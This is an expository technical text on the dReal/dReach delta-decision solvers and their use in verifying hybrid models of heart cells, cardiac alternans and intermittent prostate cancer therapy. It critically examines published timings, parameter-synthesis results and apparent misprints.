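Enclosures take time to compute, and sometimes a rough estimate is enough. If the derivative of x lies between l and u throughout the flow, then x changes by between l·t and u·t over time t. Suppose the flow is dx/dt = −x and the file bounds x between 0 and 3. The derivative then lies between −3 and 0, so a flow of at most 1 time unit from [1, 2] must end in [−2, 2]. This is much wider than the true range, but it rules out an end value between 2.5 and 3.

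Gao and colleagues found such bounds especially efficient when combined with invariants, which narrow the range of the derivative. For instance, under the invariant x ≥ 1.8, x falls at a rate of at least 1.8. A trajectory that starts at x = 2 must therefore violate the invariant within 0.111 time units, compared with an exact limit of 0.105.

### The CAPD integrator

dReal gets its enclosures from CAPD (short for "Computer Assisted Proofs in Dynamics"), a C++ library from the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Kapela, Mrozek and colleagues (2020), in *CAPD::DynSys*, explain that Mrozek started the library in the early 1990s to prove that the Lorenz system, a set of three differential equations, behaves chaotically. Such proofs need statements about whole sets of starting points, and so does dReal. Given a set of starts and a time, CAPD establishes that a solution exists for every start and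 computes bounds that contain all the solutions.

The library advances in short time steps. In each step it approximates the solution, for example with a Taylor polynomial, and adds an interval large enough to cover the approximation error. Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding errors by widening the result so that it still contains the true solution.

The main difficulty is that these widenings accumulate. For example, if a flow rotates a square without changing its size, and the integrator encloses the result in an upright box after every eighth of a turn, each new box is 1.41 times as wide as the last. After a full turn, the square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. This growth is called the wrapping effect. CAPD reduces it by storing sets as tilted shapes that turn with the flow. One of its most efficient forms, the doubleton, is the sum of a transformed copy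 of the initial box and a second, separately oriented box. More flexible curved shapes would be more accurate, but Kapela and colleagues note that the computation they require rises rapidly with the number of variables.

The library works well for many systems if the set of initial states is not too large and the integration time is not too long. But dReal begins its search with the full declared range of every variable, which may be far too large. The first enclosures can then be so wide that pruning removes nothing, and the solver has to split the box of initial states before integration helps.

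Delta-completeness also depends on the integrator, since the proof assumes that enclosures narrow as boxes shrink. Gao and colleagues (2014) report that CAPD's enclosures blow up on one system of just three equations, and that their tool did not finish in reasonable time. They add that any other tool for computing reachable sets could replace CAPD.

An unsat answer also relies on CAPD and dReal having no bugs. Kong lists certificates for unsat answers as future work, and mentions a prototype of an independent checker and a plan to generate proofs for the proof assistants Lean and Coq.

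### The atrial fibrillation runs

In 2013, Gao and colleagues ran an eight-mode version of the heart-cell model at five depths, always with delta at 0.001. The 2014 paper repeats two of these depths on a machine with the same processor, memory and operating system.

| Depth | Equations, 2013 | Variables, 2013 | Time, 2013 | Variables, 2014 | Time, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 | 88 | 699 s | 101 | 10.5 s |
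| 23 | 120 | 264 (printed as 246) | 4,528 s | 293 | 135 s |
| 31 | 160 | 352 | 8,486 s | | |
| 47 | 240 | 528 | 15,740 s | | |
| 55 | 280 | 616 | 19,990 s | | |

The largest run took about five and a half hours. From depth 7 to depth 55, the number of steps grows sevenfold and the time about 29-fold, which is less than quadratic growth and far from the exponential worst case. However, all five answers were delta-sat, so they show that the solver can find a trajectory through 56 steps, but not how long it would take to prove that no such trajectory exists. For the run at depth 23, the paper plots the witness, which covers 1,500 time units, next to simulation data.

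At depth 23, the 2014 run was 33 times as fast as the 2013 run, but the two formulas were different, so the speedup doesn't measure improvement in the solver alone. Every other heart-cell run in 2013 has 11 variables per step, which gives 264 at depth 23, so the printed 246 is probably a misprint. The 2014 runs of Gao and colleagues fit 12 variables per step plus 5 for the whole formula, which gives 293. The extra variable in each step may hold the mode number, as it does for the bouncing ball.

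The reported numbers of equations differ even more, but only because the papers count them differently. The 2014 paper lists 40 at both depth 7 and depth 23, which is five for each of the eight modes, while the 2013 paper counts five for each of the 24 steps. Four of the five equations are for the state variables, and the fifth is presumably for a clock.

Other rows of the two tables are also evidence against a general speed-up. The bouncing ball at depth 20, with the same delta and number of variables, took 39.2 seconds in 2014, almost 70 times as long as in 2013. The times for the cancer therapy model agree to a hundredth of a second although the numbers of variables differ, so Gao and colleagues probably copied them from the earlier paper. The heart-cell runs clearly became much faster, but the tables do not show how much of this came from the solver and how much from the new formula.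 Neither paper gives the initial conditions and goals of these runs, which could also have changed.

### Why unsat answers are often faster

In the 2014 paper, Gao and colleagues tested several models on both a reachable and an unreachable goal:

| Model, all at depth 3 | delta-sat | unsat |
|---|---|---|
| Heart cell, five equations per mode | 0.43 s | 0.07 s |
| Quadcopter | 13.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Heart cell, six equations per mode, first variant | 2.8 s | 5.2 s |
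| Heart cell, six equations per mode, second variant | 3.9 s | 8.9 s |

For the basic heart-cell model and the quadcopter, the solver returned unsat about five times as fast as delta-sat. It can return unsat early because it discards a box as soon as one constraint has no solution in it. If a single step of the trajectory is impossible, the solver doesn't need to examine the others closely, and a rough enclosure may be enough. For a delta-sat answer, it has to shrink the box until every constraint in every step holds to within delta. In the small example with dx/dt = −x, one forward step proved unsat, while a delta-sat answer took eleven splits.

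The 2013 bouncing-ball runs fit this explanation. When Gao and colleagues reduced delta from 0.01 to 0.001, the time for a delta-sat answer at depth 20 almost quadrupled, to 2.21 seconds. The time for an unsat answer at depth 40 hardly changed, because the solver had ruled out every point in the box long before delta mattered.

The advantage does not hold in the two heart-cell variants with six equations, where unsat took about twice as long as delta-sat, although the second variant's unsat run also used a smaller delta. To find a witness, the solver needs only one surviving box, which it may find early, whereas to prove unsat it has to empty every box for every sequence of modes the formula allows. If the trajectories pass close to the goal, rough enclosures overlap with it, and the solver has to split many times before they separate. It may also repeat the same work in many boxes. SAT solvers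 avoid such repetition by learning from each conflict and jumping back past the choices that did not cause it. Kong lists both techniques as future work for dReal's branch-and-prune procedure.

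## Heart cells: ruling out a model and finding dangerous parameters

In *Parameter Synthesis for Cardiac Cell Hybrid Models Using δ-Decisions*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2014) used dReach to ask whether a heart cell model can produce a voltage curve recorded in laboratories, and which parameter values stop a cell from responding to its neighbours. Each unknown parameter enters the formula as an extra variable that stays constant along a trajectory. An unsat answer therefore holds for every value in the parameter's range, which no number of simulations can establish.

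### Two models with four modes

A resting muscle cell in the heart's main chambers has a voltage of about −84 millivolts across its membrane. When neighbouring cells stimulate it strongly enough, the voltage rises sharply, stays high for roughly a quarter of a second and falls back. This cycle, called an action potential, makes the cell contract.

*Minimal model for human ventricular action potentials in tissue* (Bueno-Orovio, Cherry and Fenton, 2008) describes the process with four variables, and Liu and colleagues call this the BCF model. The variables are the voltage u and the channel variables, or gates, v, w and s, as in the atrial fibrillation model. A u of 0 means −84 mV, and each unit of u is 85.7 mV. The model's modes correspond to ranges of u. In the equations below, ε is the stimulus, each τ sets the strength of a current (a small τ means a strong current), and the numbers are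 for cells from the heart's outer surface.

| Mode | Range of u | Flow of u, per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.006 | ε − u/τ_o1 |
| 2 | 0.006 to 0.13 | ε − u/τ_o2 |
| 3 | 0.13 to 0.3 | ε + ws/τ_si − 1/τ_so(u) |
| 4 | above 0.3 | as in Mode 3, plus v(u − 0.3)(1.55 − u)/τ_fi |

In Modes 1 and 2, the stimulus works against an outward leak of potassium. Mode 3 adds a slow inward calcium current. Mode 4 adds the fast sodium current, which grows as the voltage u rises above 0.3 and in turn raises u further. The rise continues without any stimulus until u approaches its peak or gate v closes. Liu and colleagues therefore treat reaching Mode 4 as firing. A cell could reach Mode 4 without firing only if u passed 0.3 by a few thousandths just as the stimulus ended, because the outward current could then still pull it back.

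The second model, which Fenton and Karma published in 1998, has the same four modes but no gate s. A fixed function of the voltage replaces the gate in the calcium current.

### Firing and the spike-and-dome shape

Liu and colleagues assumed a stimulus of strength 1 that lasts 1 millisecond, and set delta to 0.0001. They put three questions to both models, each time starting from rest:

| Question | BCF | Fenton-Karma |
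|---|---|---|
| Can the cell reach Mode 4 with ε between 0.9 and 1.1? | delta-sat, 303 s | delta-sat, 216 s |
| Can it reach Mode 4 with ε between 0 and 0.25? | unsat, 2.09 s | unsat, 0.78 s |
| Can it produce a spike and dome with ε between 0.9 and 1.1? | delta-sat, 7,904 s | unsat, 0.06 s |

A working model should give the first answer. A hand calculation with ε = 1 and the published parameters agrees with it, because u in the BCF model passes 0.3 after about 0.31 ms.

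The second answer means that weak electrical noise does not make the cell fire. This is easy to confirm for the BCF model, because u rises no faster than ε in the first three modes, so a stimulus of 0.25 cannot raise it past 0.25 in a millisecond. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to the stimulus's strength, but the result depends just as much on its duration. At the same strength, a longer stimulus would raise u past 0.3 after about 1.35 ms. The queries also omit strengths between 0.25 and 0.9, and a similar calculation puts the real firing threshold near 0.33.

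The third question was meant to distinguish between the models. In cells from the heart's outer surface, the voltage peaks, dips into a notch and then rises to a rounded plateau. Cells from the inner surface lack this spike-and-dome shape. In Bueno-Orovio and colleagues' model of outer-surface cells, the notch is at 7 mV and the plateau at 23 mV, or about 1.06 and 1.25 on the scale of u.

To express the shape, Liu and colleagues added three modes after Mode 4. The system enters Mode 5, where the stimulus is off, after 1 ms. It enters Mode 6 after 10 ms and Mode 7 after 30 ms. Mode 6 has the invariant 1.0 ≤ u ≤ 1.15, for the notch, and Mode 7 has 1.18 ≤ u ≤ 2.0, for the dome, so a cell that reaches Mode 7 has the right shape.

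For the Fenton-Karma model, the unsat answer covers the following box:

- u = 0, v = 1 and w = 1 at the start
- ε between 0.9 and 1.1
- τ_si between 1 and 2
- u_s, the voltage around which the calcium current switches on, between 0.5 and 2

All other parameters were fixed. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model cannot produce the shape with reasonable parameter values and is therefore unsuitable for studying surface cells. This conclusion is broader than their result, which covers only a box of values for two of the model's many parameters. The range for τ_si includes 1.8875, the value that Bueno-Orovio and colleagues fitted to surface cells in their own model, but not 2.9 and 3.4, the values they fitted to cells deeper in the heart wall.

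The paper's description of the refutation also has a problem. Mode 6 keeps the voltage u at or below 1.15 until the jump, Mode 7 requires u to be at least 1.18 from the start, and the paper mentions no reset of u between them. Without a reset, u cannot skip from 1.15 to 1.18, so no cell model could reach Mode 7, and unsat would be correct for both models.

Yet dReach found a witness for the BCF model. The formula's 89 variables fit a path of exactly seven steps, which leaves no room for an extra mode between the notch and the dome. Either the model files used different conditions from the printed ones, or the solver did not enforce the invariants on the witness, which is possible because the invariant formula that Gao and colleagues published in 2014 loses its effect under delta-weakening. The Fenton-Karma refutation may be sound if the files had different conditions, but if the invariants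 were as printed, it is not evidence about heart cells. The speed of the refutation is consistent with a simple contradiction, since dReach refuted this 119-variable formula in less than a tenth of the time it needed for the 53-variable formula with a weak stimulus. A user could settle the matter by making Mode 6 the goal. If the Fenton-Karma cell could reach the notch, the contradiction would have to lie in the last jump or in Mode 7.

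The biological conclusion has support separate from dReach. Bueno-Orovio and colleagues had already reported in 2008 that the three-variable model could not reproduce spike-and-dome shapes accurately, and they added the fourth variable for that reason. *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models*, a later review, gives the same account. dReach could add a proof over a range of parameters, but the printed conditions leave that proof in doubt.

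### Parameters that stop a cell from firing

Grosu, Batt and colleagues explain in *From Cardiac Cells to Genetic Regulatory Networks* that a patch of heart cells that no longer fire blocks the electrical wave that crosses the heart with each beat. The wave may then start to rotate around the patch, which causes a dangerously fast heartbeat (tachycardia), and may break up into disordered electrical activity (fibrillation).

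Liu and colleagues therefore looked for parameter values at which the BCF cell cannot reach Mode 4. A "safe" verdict from dReach means that this mode is unreachable, which is the medically dangerous case.

For τ_o1, which controls the leak in Mode 1, they ran a binary search between 0 and 0.01. Each query tests the midpoint of the interval, and the search continues in the lower half if the answer is delta-sat or the upper half if it is unsat. It stops when the interval is no wider than delta, which takes seven queries here. The search found a threshold of 0.006. A similar search for τ_o2, which controls the leak in Mode 2, gave 0.13.

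Each query in such a search tests a single value, so any conclusion about the values in between assumes that a cell which fires at one value of the parameter also fires at every higher value. Liu and colleagues do not state this assumption, but they did not need it for the dangerous side. They ran dReach again on each whole range, and it returned unsat for τ_o1 between 0 and 0.006 in 0.76 seconds and for τ_o2 between 0 and 0.13 in 0.32 seconds. This proves that no value in either range lets the cell fire, with the other parameters at their given values. Their conclusion that the cell fires above the thresholds is still inferred from delta-sat answers at single points.

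Both thresholds also follow from the equations. With ε = 1, the flow in Mode 1 is 1 − u/τ_o1, so u levels off at τ_o1. The cell can therefore leave Mode 1 only if τ_o1 is above 0.006, the voltage at which Mode 2 begins. Likewise, u levels off at τ_o2 in Mode 2, so the cell can reach Mode 3 only if τ_o2 is above 0.13. The search thus recovered two constants that were already in the model. The calculation also confirms the assumption behind the search, because a larger τ always means a weaker leak. Both limits depend on the stimulus. At a strength of 1.1, the first would fall to about 0.00545.

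Delta makes the first threshold slightly imprecise. The weakened formula allows an error of 0.0001 at the end of the flow and another 0.0001 in the guard, so dReach may return delta-sat for a τ_o1 as low as 0.0058, although the cell doesn't fire at that value. This hardly matters in practice, because the published τ_o1 for a healthy surface cell is 400. The published τ_o2 for the same cell is 6, about 46 times its threshold.

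Grosu and colleagues had earlier found nearly the same limits with Rovergene, a tool for analysing networks of genes. Rovergene cannot handle the model's S-shaped functions, so they replaced the curves with 26 straight segments. Their model uses the reciprocals of the τ values, so their limits of 166.95 and 7.70 correspond to τ values of 0.00599 and 0.1299. dReach worked on the original equations, so its unsat answers don't depend on how closely straight segments match the curves.

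### A fitted line with the wrong sign

Whether the cell gets from Mode 3 to Mode 4 depends on the outward current 1/τ_so(u). The function τ_so(u) is a weighted average of two parameters, τ_so1 and τ_so2, and it moves from the first towards the second as the voltage rises. Liu and colleagues picked values of τ_so2 between 0 and 100, ran a binary search for τ_so1 between 0 and 5 at each of them, and fitted a straight line to the thresholds. They report that the cell cannot fire if

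6.2·τ_so1 + τ_so2 ≥ 9.9.

The sign in the printed condition should be ≤. According to the paper's text, the cell fails to fire when τ_so1 is below its threshold, which makes physical sense because a small τ_so means a strong outward current. The paper's example of a cell that does not fire has τ_so1 = 1.2 and τ_so2 = 1.0, which gives 8.44. The healthy surface cell of Bueno-Orovio and colleagues has τ_so1 = 30.0181 and τ_so2 = 0.9957, which gives 187.1. As printed, the condition would swap the healthy and diseased labels for these two cells.

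With the sign reversed, the line is plausible. At u = 0.2, near the middle of Mode 3, the weights in the average are 86 per cent for τ_so1 and 14 per cent for τ_so2. Their ratio is 6.3, close to the fitted value of 6.2.

But a regression line passes between the data points, so it guarantees nothing about the parameter pairs on either side. For example, τ_so1 = 1.4 and τ_so2 = 1.0 give 9.68, which is on the non-firing side. Yet with the other parameters at their published values and a stimulus of strength 1, u reaches 0.3 after about 0.8 ms, before the stimulus ends. Most of the sampled range of τ_so2 is also above 9.9, where the line would put the threshold for τ_so1 below zero.

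Liu and colleagues ran one query on a box of these two parameters, and dReach returned unsat in 0.11 seconds. This result cannot be right as printed. The table lists τ_so1 twice, first between 10 and 40 and then between 0.5 and 2, so one entry is presumably meant to be τ_so2. If it is the second, the box contains the healthy surface cell, which fires. If it is the first, the box still contains many pairs for which u rises past 0.3 in time. The file may have contained other ranges, or another constraint may have excluded every trajectory, as the velocity range did for the bouncing ball. So only the searches at sampled points and the regression support the third condition, while unsat answers on whole ranges support the first two.

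### Alternans under repeated pacing

All of these queries concern a single stimulus, but some dangerous rhythms appear only when stimuli follow each other quickly. One is alternans, in which a cell paced at a steady rate alternates between long and short action potentials, and which can precede fibrillation. In *Bifurcation Analysis of Cardiac Alternans Using δ-Decidability*, Islam, Byrne and colleagues (2016) used dReach to find the parameter values at which alternans begins.

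They chose the Mitchell-Schaeffer model, which has only two variables, a voltage v scaled from 0 to 1 and a gate h:

- dv/dt = hv²(1 − v)/τ_in − v/τ_out + stimulus
- dh/dt = (1 − h)/τ_open while v is below 0.1, and −h/τ_close otherwise

The stimulus has a strength of 0.2 and lasts 1 ms in every cycle. The automaton has 11 modes. It models the cell's dynamics and uses clocks to measure how long the voltage stays above a threshold in each beat. It skips two beats while the cell settles, then compares these durations for the next two. The cell shows alternans if their ratio differs from 1 by more than a chosen tolerance.

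A delta-sat answer could be a false alarm, so Islam and colleagues arranged the search to rely only on unsat. For a given range of a parameter, they ask two questions:

1. Is there a value in the range for which the cell shows alternans? If the answer is unsat, the whole range is free of alternans.
2. Is there a value for which it does not? If the answer is unsat, every value in the range produces alternans.

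If both queries return delta-sat, the algorithm halves the range and repeats them on each half. It stops splitting a piece that is no wider than delta and reports it as uncertain. The cycle length is the time between stimuli. The results below use a tolerance of 0.01.

| Parameter | Alternans | No alternans | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle length (ms) | 300 to 332.4714 | from 332.4716 | 22.5 hours |
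| τ_in | 0.3 to 0.3729 | 0.3730 to 0.4 | 48.9 hours |
| τ_out | 4.9995 to 6 | 3 to 4.9990 | 18.3 hours |
| τ_close | 131.8586 to 150 | 130 to 131.8584 | 23.6 hours |
| τ_open | 7.5 to 20 | none found | 30.6 hours |

In this model, alternans thus begins when pacing exceeds about 180 beats per minute. The solver locates the boundary to within 0.0002 ms, but changing the tolerance in the definition moves it much further. With a tolerance of 0.05 the boundary lies near 318.57 ms, and with 0.1 near 311.91 ms, more than 20 ms below the value in the table. Islam and colleagues point out that the computed boundary approaches the true one as the tolerance goes to zero.

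The verdicts also rest on a single pair of beats. The paper's definition requires the difference to appear between every two consecutive beats after the settling period, but the runs stop after the fourth beat, so a cell that needs longer to settle could be misclassified. The order of the two questions creates another risk. If the automaton has no complete trajectory for some range, perhaps because the cell misses a beat, the answer to both questions is unsat. The algorithm stops after the first question and records the range as free of alternans. Asking the second question as well would expose such a case.

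The search handles one parameter at a time, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Islam, Cleaveland and colleagues varied two or three at once in *Probabilistic reachability for multi-parameter bifurcation analysis of cardiac alternans* (2019). They cut the automaton to five modes and used SReach, a tool that draws random parameter values and runs dReach on each. Their algorithm classifies a box of parameter values by the estimated probability of alternans, for example above 0.9 or below 0.1, and splits the box if the estimate falls in between. They found that short cycles, a low τ_in and high values of τ_out and τ_close favour alternans, which agrees with the one-parameter results. They acknowledge that sampling gives up soundness. A box in the alternans class may contain values that do not produce alternans, which an unsat answer for the whole box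 would have ruled out.

### Pacemakers

The next step would be to check a device that controls the heart, but the pacemaker studies here used tools other than dReach. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues modelled a dual-chamber pacemaker from the manufacturer Boston Scientific's specifications and verified it in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. Such a model can be checked without a delta, but it represents the heart only as clocks and events, so it leaves out the cells' voltage curves.

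Chen, Diciolla and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative verification of implantable cardiac pacemakers over hybrid heart models*, kept continuous dynamics in the heart model and built their own framework for approximate quantitative verification. Andalam, Malik and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid Automata Model of the Heart for Formal Verification of Pacemakers*, proposed a benchmark in which a network of more than 100 hybrid automata reproduces the heart's conduction system and its interaction with a pacemaker. The alternans search took about a day for one parameter of a single two-variable cell over four beats, so a network of this size would be far harder for dReach.

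## Cancer therapy: choosing treatment parameters from solver answers

Hormone therapy for advanced prostate cancer lowers androgens, the hormones that most of the cancer cells depend on. Under continuous treatment, patients relapse after a median of 18 to 24 months, because cells that don't need androgens multiply. Intermittent treatment stops when a blood marker, prostate-specific antigen (PSA), has fallen to a threshold r₀, and resumes when PSA has risen to a higher threshold r₁. Trials found that intermittent treatment improves quality of life, but whether it also delays relapse depends on the patient and the schedule. *Towards Personalized Prostate Cancer Therapy Using Delta-Reachability Analysis* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2014) uses dReach to choose the two thresholds for individual patients.

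This is a parameter synthesis problem, which *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models* (Liu, 2020) defines as finding parameter values for which a hybrid automaton reaches a given set of states. The thresholds enter the formula as variables with a range, like the unknown parameters of the heart cells, but here the goal is a good outcome. If dReach returns delta-sat, the user takes a value for each threshold from the witness.

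### The hormone therapy model

The model has two modes, on treatment and off treatment. Its main variables are the hormone-sensitive cells x, the resistant cells y and the androgen level z. PSA is a weighted sum of x and y. On treatment, the variables follow these equations:

- dx/dt = (α_x/(1 + e^((k1−z)k2)) − β_x/(1 + e^((z−k3)k4)) − m(1 − z/z₀) − λ)x + μ_x
- dy/dt = m(1 − z/z₀)x + (α_y(1 − d·z/z₀) − β_y)y
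- dz/dt = −z/τ + μ_z

The two sigmoids make sensitive cells divide when androgen is plentiful and die when it is scarce. The terms with m turn a few sensitive cells into resistant ones. Off treatment, the androgen level returns to its normal value z₀.

Liu and colleagues fitted the rates to PSA measurements from clinical trials. With the values for their Patient 1 and d = 1, the equations give these approximate daily changes, leaving out the small constant inflow μ_x and the conversion of sensitive cells:

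| Cells | Androgen near zero | Androgen normal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | −3.0% | +0.8% |
| Resistant | +0.7% | −1.7% |

Treatment therefore suppresses one cell population but favours the resistant one. The resistant cells decline over time only if the average androgen level stays above about 31 per cent of normal, so a good schedule must include long enough breaks from treatment.

The value of d, which controls how androgen affects resistant cells, was uncertain. Liu and colleagues compared three hypotheses by checking whether any schedule could prevent a relapse for 365 days. They defined "no relapse" by two invariants, PSA between 0 and 30 and y between 0 and 1. The lower threshold could range from 0 to 7.99 ng/ml and the upper one from 8 to 15. They set delta to 0.001.

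| Resistant cells at normal androgen | d | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| grow as fast as without androgen | 0 | unsat | 3.94 s |
| stop growing | 0.31 | unsat | 5.26 s |
| decline | 1 | delta-sat | 472 s |

The first answer is easy to check. With d = 0, the resistant cells grow by 0.74 per cent a day whatever the schedule, so they increase 15-fold in a year. If y starts above 0.067, it must pass 1 within that year.

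Liu and colleagues rejected the first two hypotheses because Patient 1 had avoided a relapse for years. But the unsat answers came from queries that varied only the thresholds and fixed all rates at Patient 1's values. If resistant cells divided only slightly faster than they died, y could stay below 1 for a year even with d = 0. Rejecting a hypothesis outright would require a query that also lets the growth and death rates vary.

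A similar limit applies to their comparison with an older model by Ideta and colleagues, in which cell growth responds to androgen along a flatter curve. In the trials, PSA often halved within 60 days of treatment. dReach found this possible in the new model and impossible in the old one for x between 20 and 30 at the start. Liu and colleagues took this result as evidence for sigmoid curves, but they listed a range only for x, so the older model might reproduce the drop in PSA with other parameter values.

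### Schedules for four patients

Liu and colleagues then adopted d = 1 and ran the same query with the fitted rates of four patients:

| Patient | Answer | r₀ (ng/ml) | r₁ (ng/ml) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delta-sat | 5.2 | 10.8 | 526 s |
| 11 | unsat | none | none | 0.3 s |
| 15 | delta-sat | 1.9 | 8.0 | 203 s |
| 26 | delta-sat | 4.6 | 10.7 | 28 s |

The paper's list of runs assigns the unsat answer to Patient 15, but its table of schedules and its discussion assign it to Patient 11. The times above are based on the assumption that the list swapped the two patients.

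Patient 11's fitted rates do not explain why no schedule works. The resistant cells grow by 0.84 per cent a day without androgen and decline by 1.58 per cent a day at the normal androgen level, much as in Patient 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the resistant population had already grown large by the late phase of the trial. If y started above 1, it would violate the invariant immediately, and the answer would be unsat even for a schedule that shrank the tumour. The short solving time is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

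The delta-sat times are long for such a small automaton. Gao and colleagues had used an earlier version of the model as a benchmark at depth 2, and dReach took 346 seconds with delta at 0.005 and 363 seconds with delta at 0.002. That formula has 41 variables. The quadcopter formula at depth 3 has 161, but dReach solved it in 13.8 seconds, so the number of variables was not the main reason for the long times.

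### Why a witness is only a candidate

The search for treatment thresholds looks for a delta-sat answer, which establishes only that the thresholds work in the weakened model, whereas a safety check looks for unsat, which is exact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their heart-cell paper that a smaller delta can limit false witnesses but not rule them out in general.

The problem matters more for therapy because "no relapse" consists entirely of invariants, which have no effect in the literal delta-weakening of the 2014 encoding. A solver that followed that encoding exactly could return a schedule under which the patient relapses mid-year. Liu and colleagues also simulated witness trajectories for Patient 1, and those simulations should expose an error of that size.

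Nor does the solver look for the best schedule. It returns any pair of thresholds that survives its search, and Patient 15's upper threshold of 8.0 lies exactly on the edge of the permitted range. Small changes can matter, too. For one invented patient, Liu and colleagues found that thresholds of 4 and 10 did not help, while raising the upper one to 10.6 avoided or delayed the relapse. (They print this patient's death rate for resistant cells as 0.189 per day, presumably instead of 0.0189, since at 0.189 those cells would die out under any schedule.)

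A second query, an ordinary safety check, can prove that a candidate schedule prevents relapse for 365 days. The user fixes the thresholds at the witness's values, makes relapse the unsafe set, and asks whether the model can reach it in that time. If the answer is unsat for every number of jumps possible in that time, the schedule prevents relapse in the original model.

### A query and its complement

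The search for alternans in heart cells sorted whole ranges of a parameter using two opposite queries on each. Shmarov and Zuliani (2014), in *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters*, do the same for reachability in general. They use one query to check whether some value in a box of parameter values lets the system reach the goal in step k, and a complement query to check whether some value in the box lets the system go through step k without ever entering the goal.

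The algorithm classifies a box only from unsat answers. It labels the box "never reaches" if the query is unsat and "always reaches" if the complement query is unsat. If both queries are delta-sat, the box is undecided and the algorithm splits it. Such a box may contain both parameter values that reach and values that don't, or one of the queries may be unsatisfiable despite its delta-sat answer.

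For example, suppose a patient's PSA starts at 10 and falls on treatment according to dv/dt = −pv, where p is unknown but lies between 0.01 and 0.05 per day. The goal is a PSA of 5 or less within 30 days. After 30 days PSA is 10e^(−30p), so the exact boundary is p = ln 2/30, or about 0.0231. With a small delta, the solver would sort the range as follows:

| Range of p | Can PSA reach 5? | Can PSA stay above 5? | Result |
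|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | delta-sat | delta-sat | undecided |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | delta-sat | unsat | always reaches |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | delta-sat | delta-sat | undecided |
| 0.01 to 0.02 | unsat | not needed | never reaches |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | delta-sat | delta-sat | undecided |
| 0.025 to 0.03 | delta-sat | unsat | always reaches |
| 0.02 to 0.025 | delta-sat | delta-sat | undecided |

After three splits, only an eighth of the range is undecided, and each further split halves that part. But with delta fixed at 0.001, values of p within roughly 0.00001 of the boundary can satisfy both weakened formulas, so the solver may never decide them. Shmarov and Zuliani point out that no fixed delta can decide every interval, so an algorithm may have to reduce delta as it splits.

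This method requires a deterministic system, in which each parameter value leads to exactly one trajectory. Shmarov and Zuliani require that the start of a flow determine its end after any given time, that each jump have a single result, and that no more than one jump be possible at any time. The moment of the jump must also be fixed. Henzinger's thermostat is not deterministic because its heater may come on anywhere between 19 and 18 degrees. For the same parameter value, one trajectory might then reach the goal while another avoids it. Both queries would be truly satisfiable, so the box would stay undecided however small it became. In the thermostat from Shmarov and Zuliani (2014), *ProbReach*, the heater can come on only at exactly 18 degrees, because the cooling mode has the invariant x ≥ 18 and the guard x ≤ 18.

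The complement query describes only trajectories that get as far as step k, so determinism alone is not enough. Suppose the goal lies in a patient's second treatment period, and for some values of p, PSA never rises enough to start that period. Those values satisfy neither query. If all other values in the box reach the goal, the complement query is unsat, and the algorithm wrongly classifies the whole box as "always reaches". The user must therefore ensure that every value in the box gets to step k.

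The complement is also easy to write incorrectly. In the thermostat file, the goal is a temperature between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees when a clock reads 6. The complement should be a temperature outside this range at the same clock reading. The published file instead joins the two temperature conditions and the clock condition with "or", so the complement already holds when the heater comes on at 18 degrees. The complement query could therefore never be unsat for starting temperatures that lead to heating, and the tool could not classify any of them as "always reaches".

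### Fitting models to measurements with BioPSy

A therapy model's accuracy depends on the rates fitted to the patient's data. Ordinary fitting returns a single best estimate, whereas *BioPSy* (Madsen, Shmarov and Zuliani, 2015) computes the set of all parameter values that agree with the measurements. The tool takes a biological model, a time series, a noise tolerance and a list of unknown parameters. It uses dReal to sort boxes of parameter values into those where every value fits the data, those where no value fits and those that remain undecided at the chosen precision.

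BioPSy works through the measurements one at a time and keeps only the parameter values that are still possible. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, the equation is dx/dt = kt, and the measured values of x are 0, 1, 4 and 9 at times 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a tolerance of 0.1. Since x = kt²/2, the second measurement restricts k to between 1.8 and 2.2, the third to between 1.95 and 2.05, and the fourth to between 1.978 and 2.022.

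They also applied the tool to a patient who had received five periods of hormone therapy over six years, with four or five measurements in each. The two unknowns were the division rate of resistant cells, α_y, and the death rate of sensitive cells, β_x, both between 0 and 0.05 per day. After 12 hours of computation, the values that fitted all the data formed a small region, with α_y between 0.0211 and 0.025 and β_x between 0.0325 and 0.0332. Liu and colleagues had used an α_y of 0.0242 for all four of their patients, which is within this range, but their values of β_x were lower, between 0.01 and 0.0201. The two studies may have fitted different patients or fixed the other rates differently.

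Checking a given set of values is easier than finding all of them. Madsen and colleagues estimated four rates with seven standard fitting methods and used BioPSy to test each result against the five treatment periods. Only one estimate passed all five tests, and it is biologically impossible because it gives both kinds of cell negative division rates and the resistant cells a negative death rate. It also implies that resistant cells decline by about 4 per cent a day without androgen, whereas in Liu and colleagues' work they grow. A model can therefore be guaranteed to fit the measurements and still be wrong about what causes relapse.

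BioPSy handled only models without jumps, so it analyzed each treatment period separately. Shmarov (2016) reports in lecture slides that the approach was later extended to hybrid systems.

### From the model to the patient

For a patient, a delta-sat answer suggests a schedule worth checking. Even if the follow-up query proves that the schedule works, the proof covers only one set of fitted rates and one year, which is shorter than the median time to relapse under continuous treatment. Liu and colleagues interpret unsat to mean that androgen suppression is unsuitable and the patient needs another therapy. This goes beyond the result, which excludes only schedules within the chosen threshold ranges, for a model with one set of fitted rates and one starting state.

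When the rates are uncertain, it is better to fix the thresholds, let the rates vary over the whole range that fits the patient's data, and ask whether relapse is reachable. An unsat answer then applies to every combination of rates in that range. If the user instead adds the rates to the unknowns, dReach can choose them along with the thresholds, and the witness may describe a schedule that works only for unusually favourable rates.

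Later work added randomness to the model. *Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis for Personalized Cancer Therapy Design* (2015) describes a first attempt to optimise intermittent therapy with a stochastic hybrid automaton. For a version of the prostate model with random parameters, Shmarov and Zuliani proved that the probability of reaching the unsafe region lies between 0.4738 and 0.4744. The narrow interval shows how precise the calculation is, not how well the model predicts relapse in patients.

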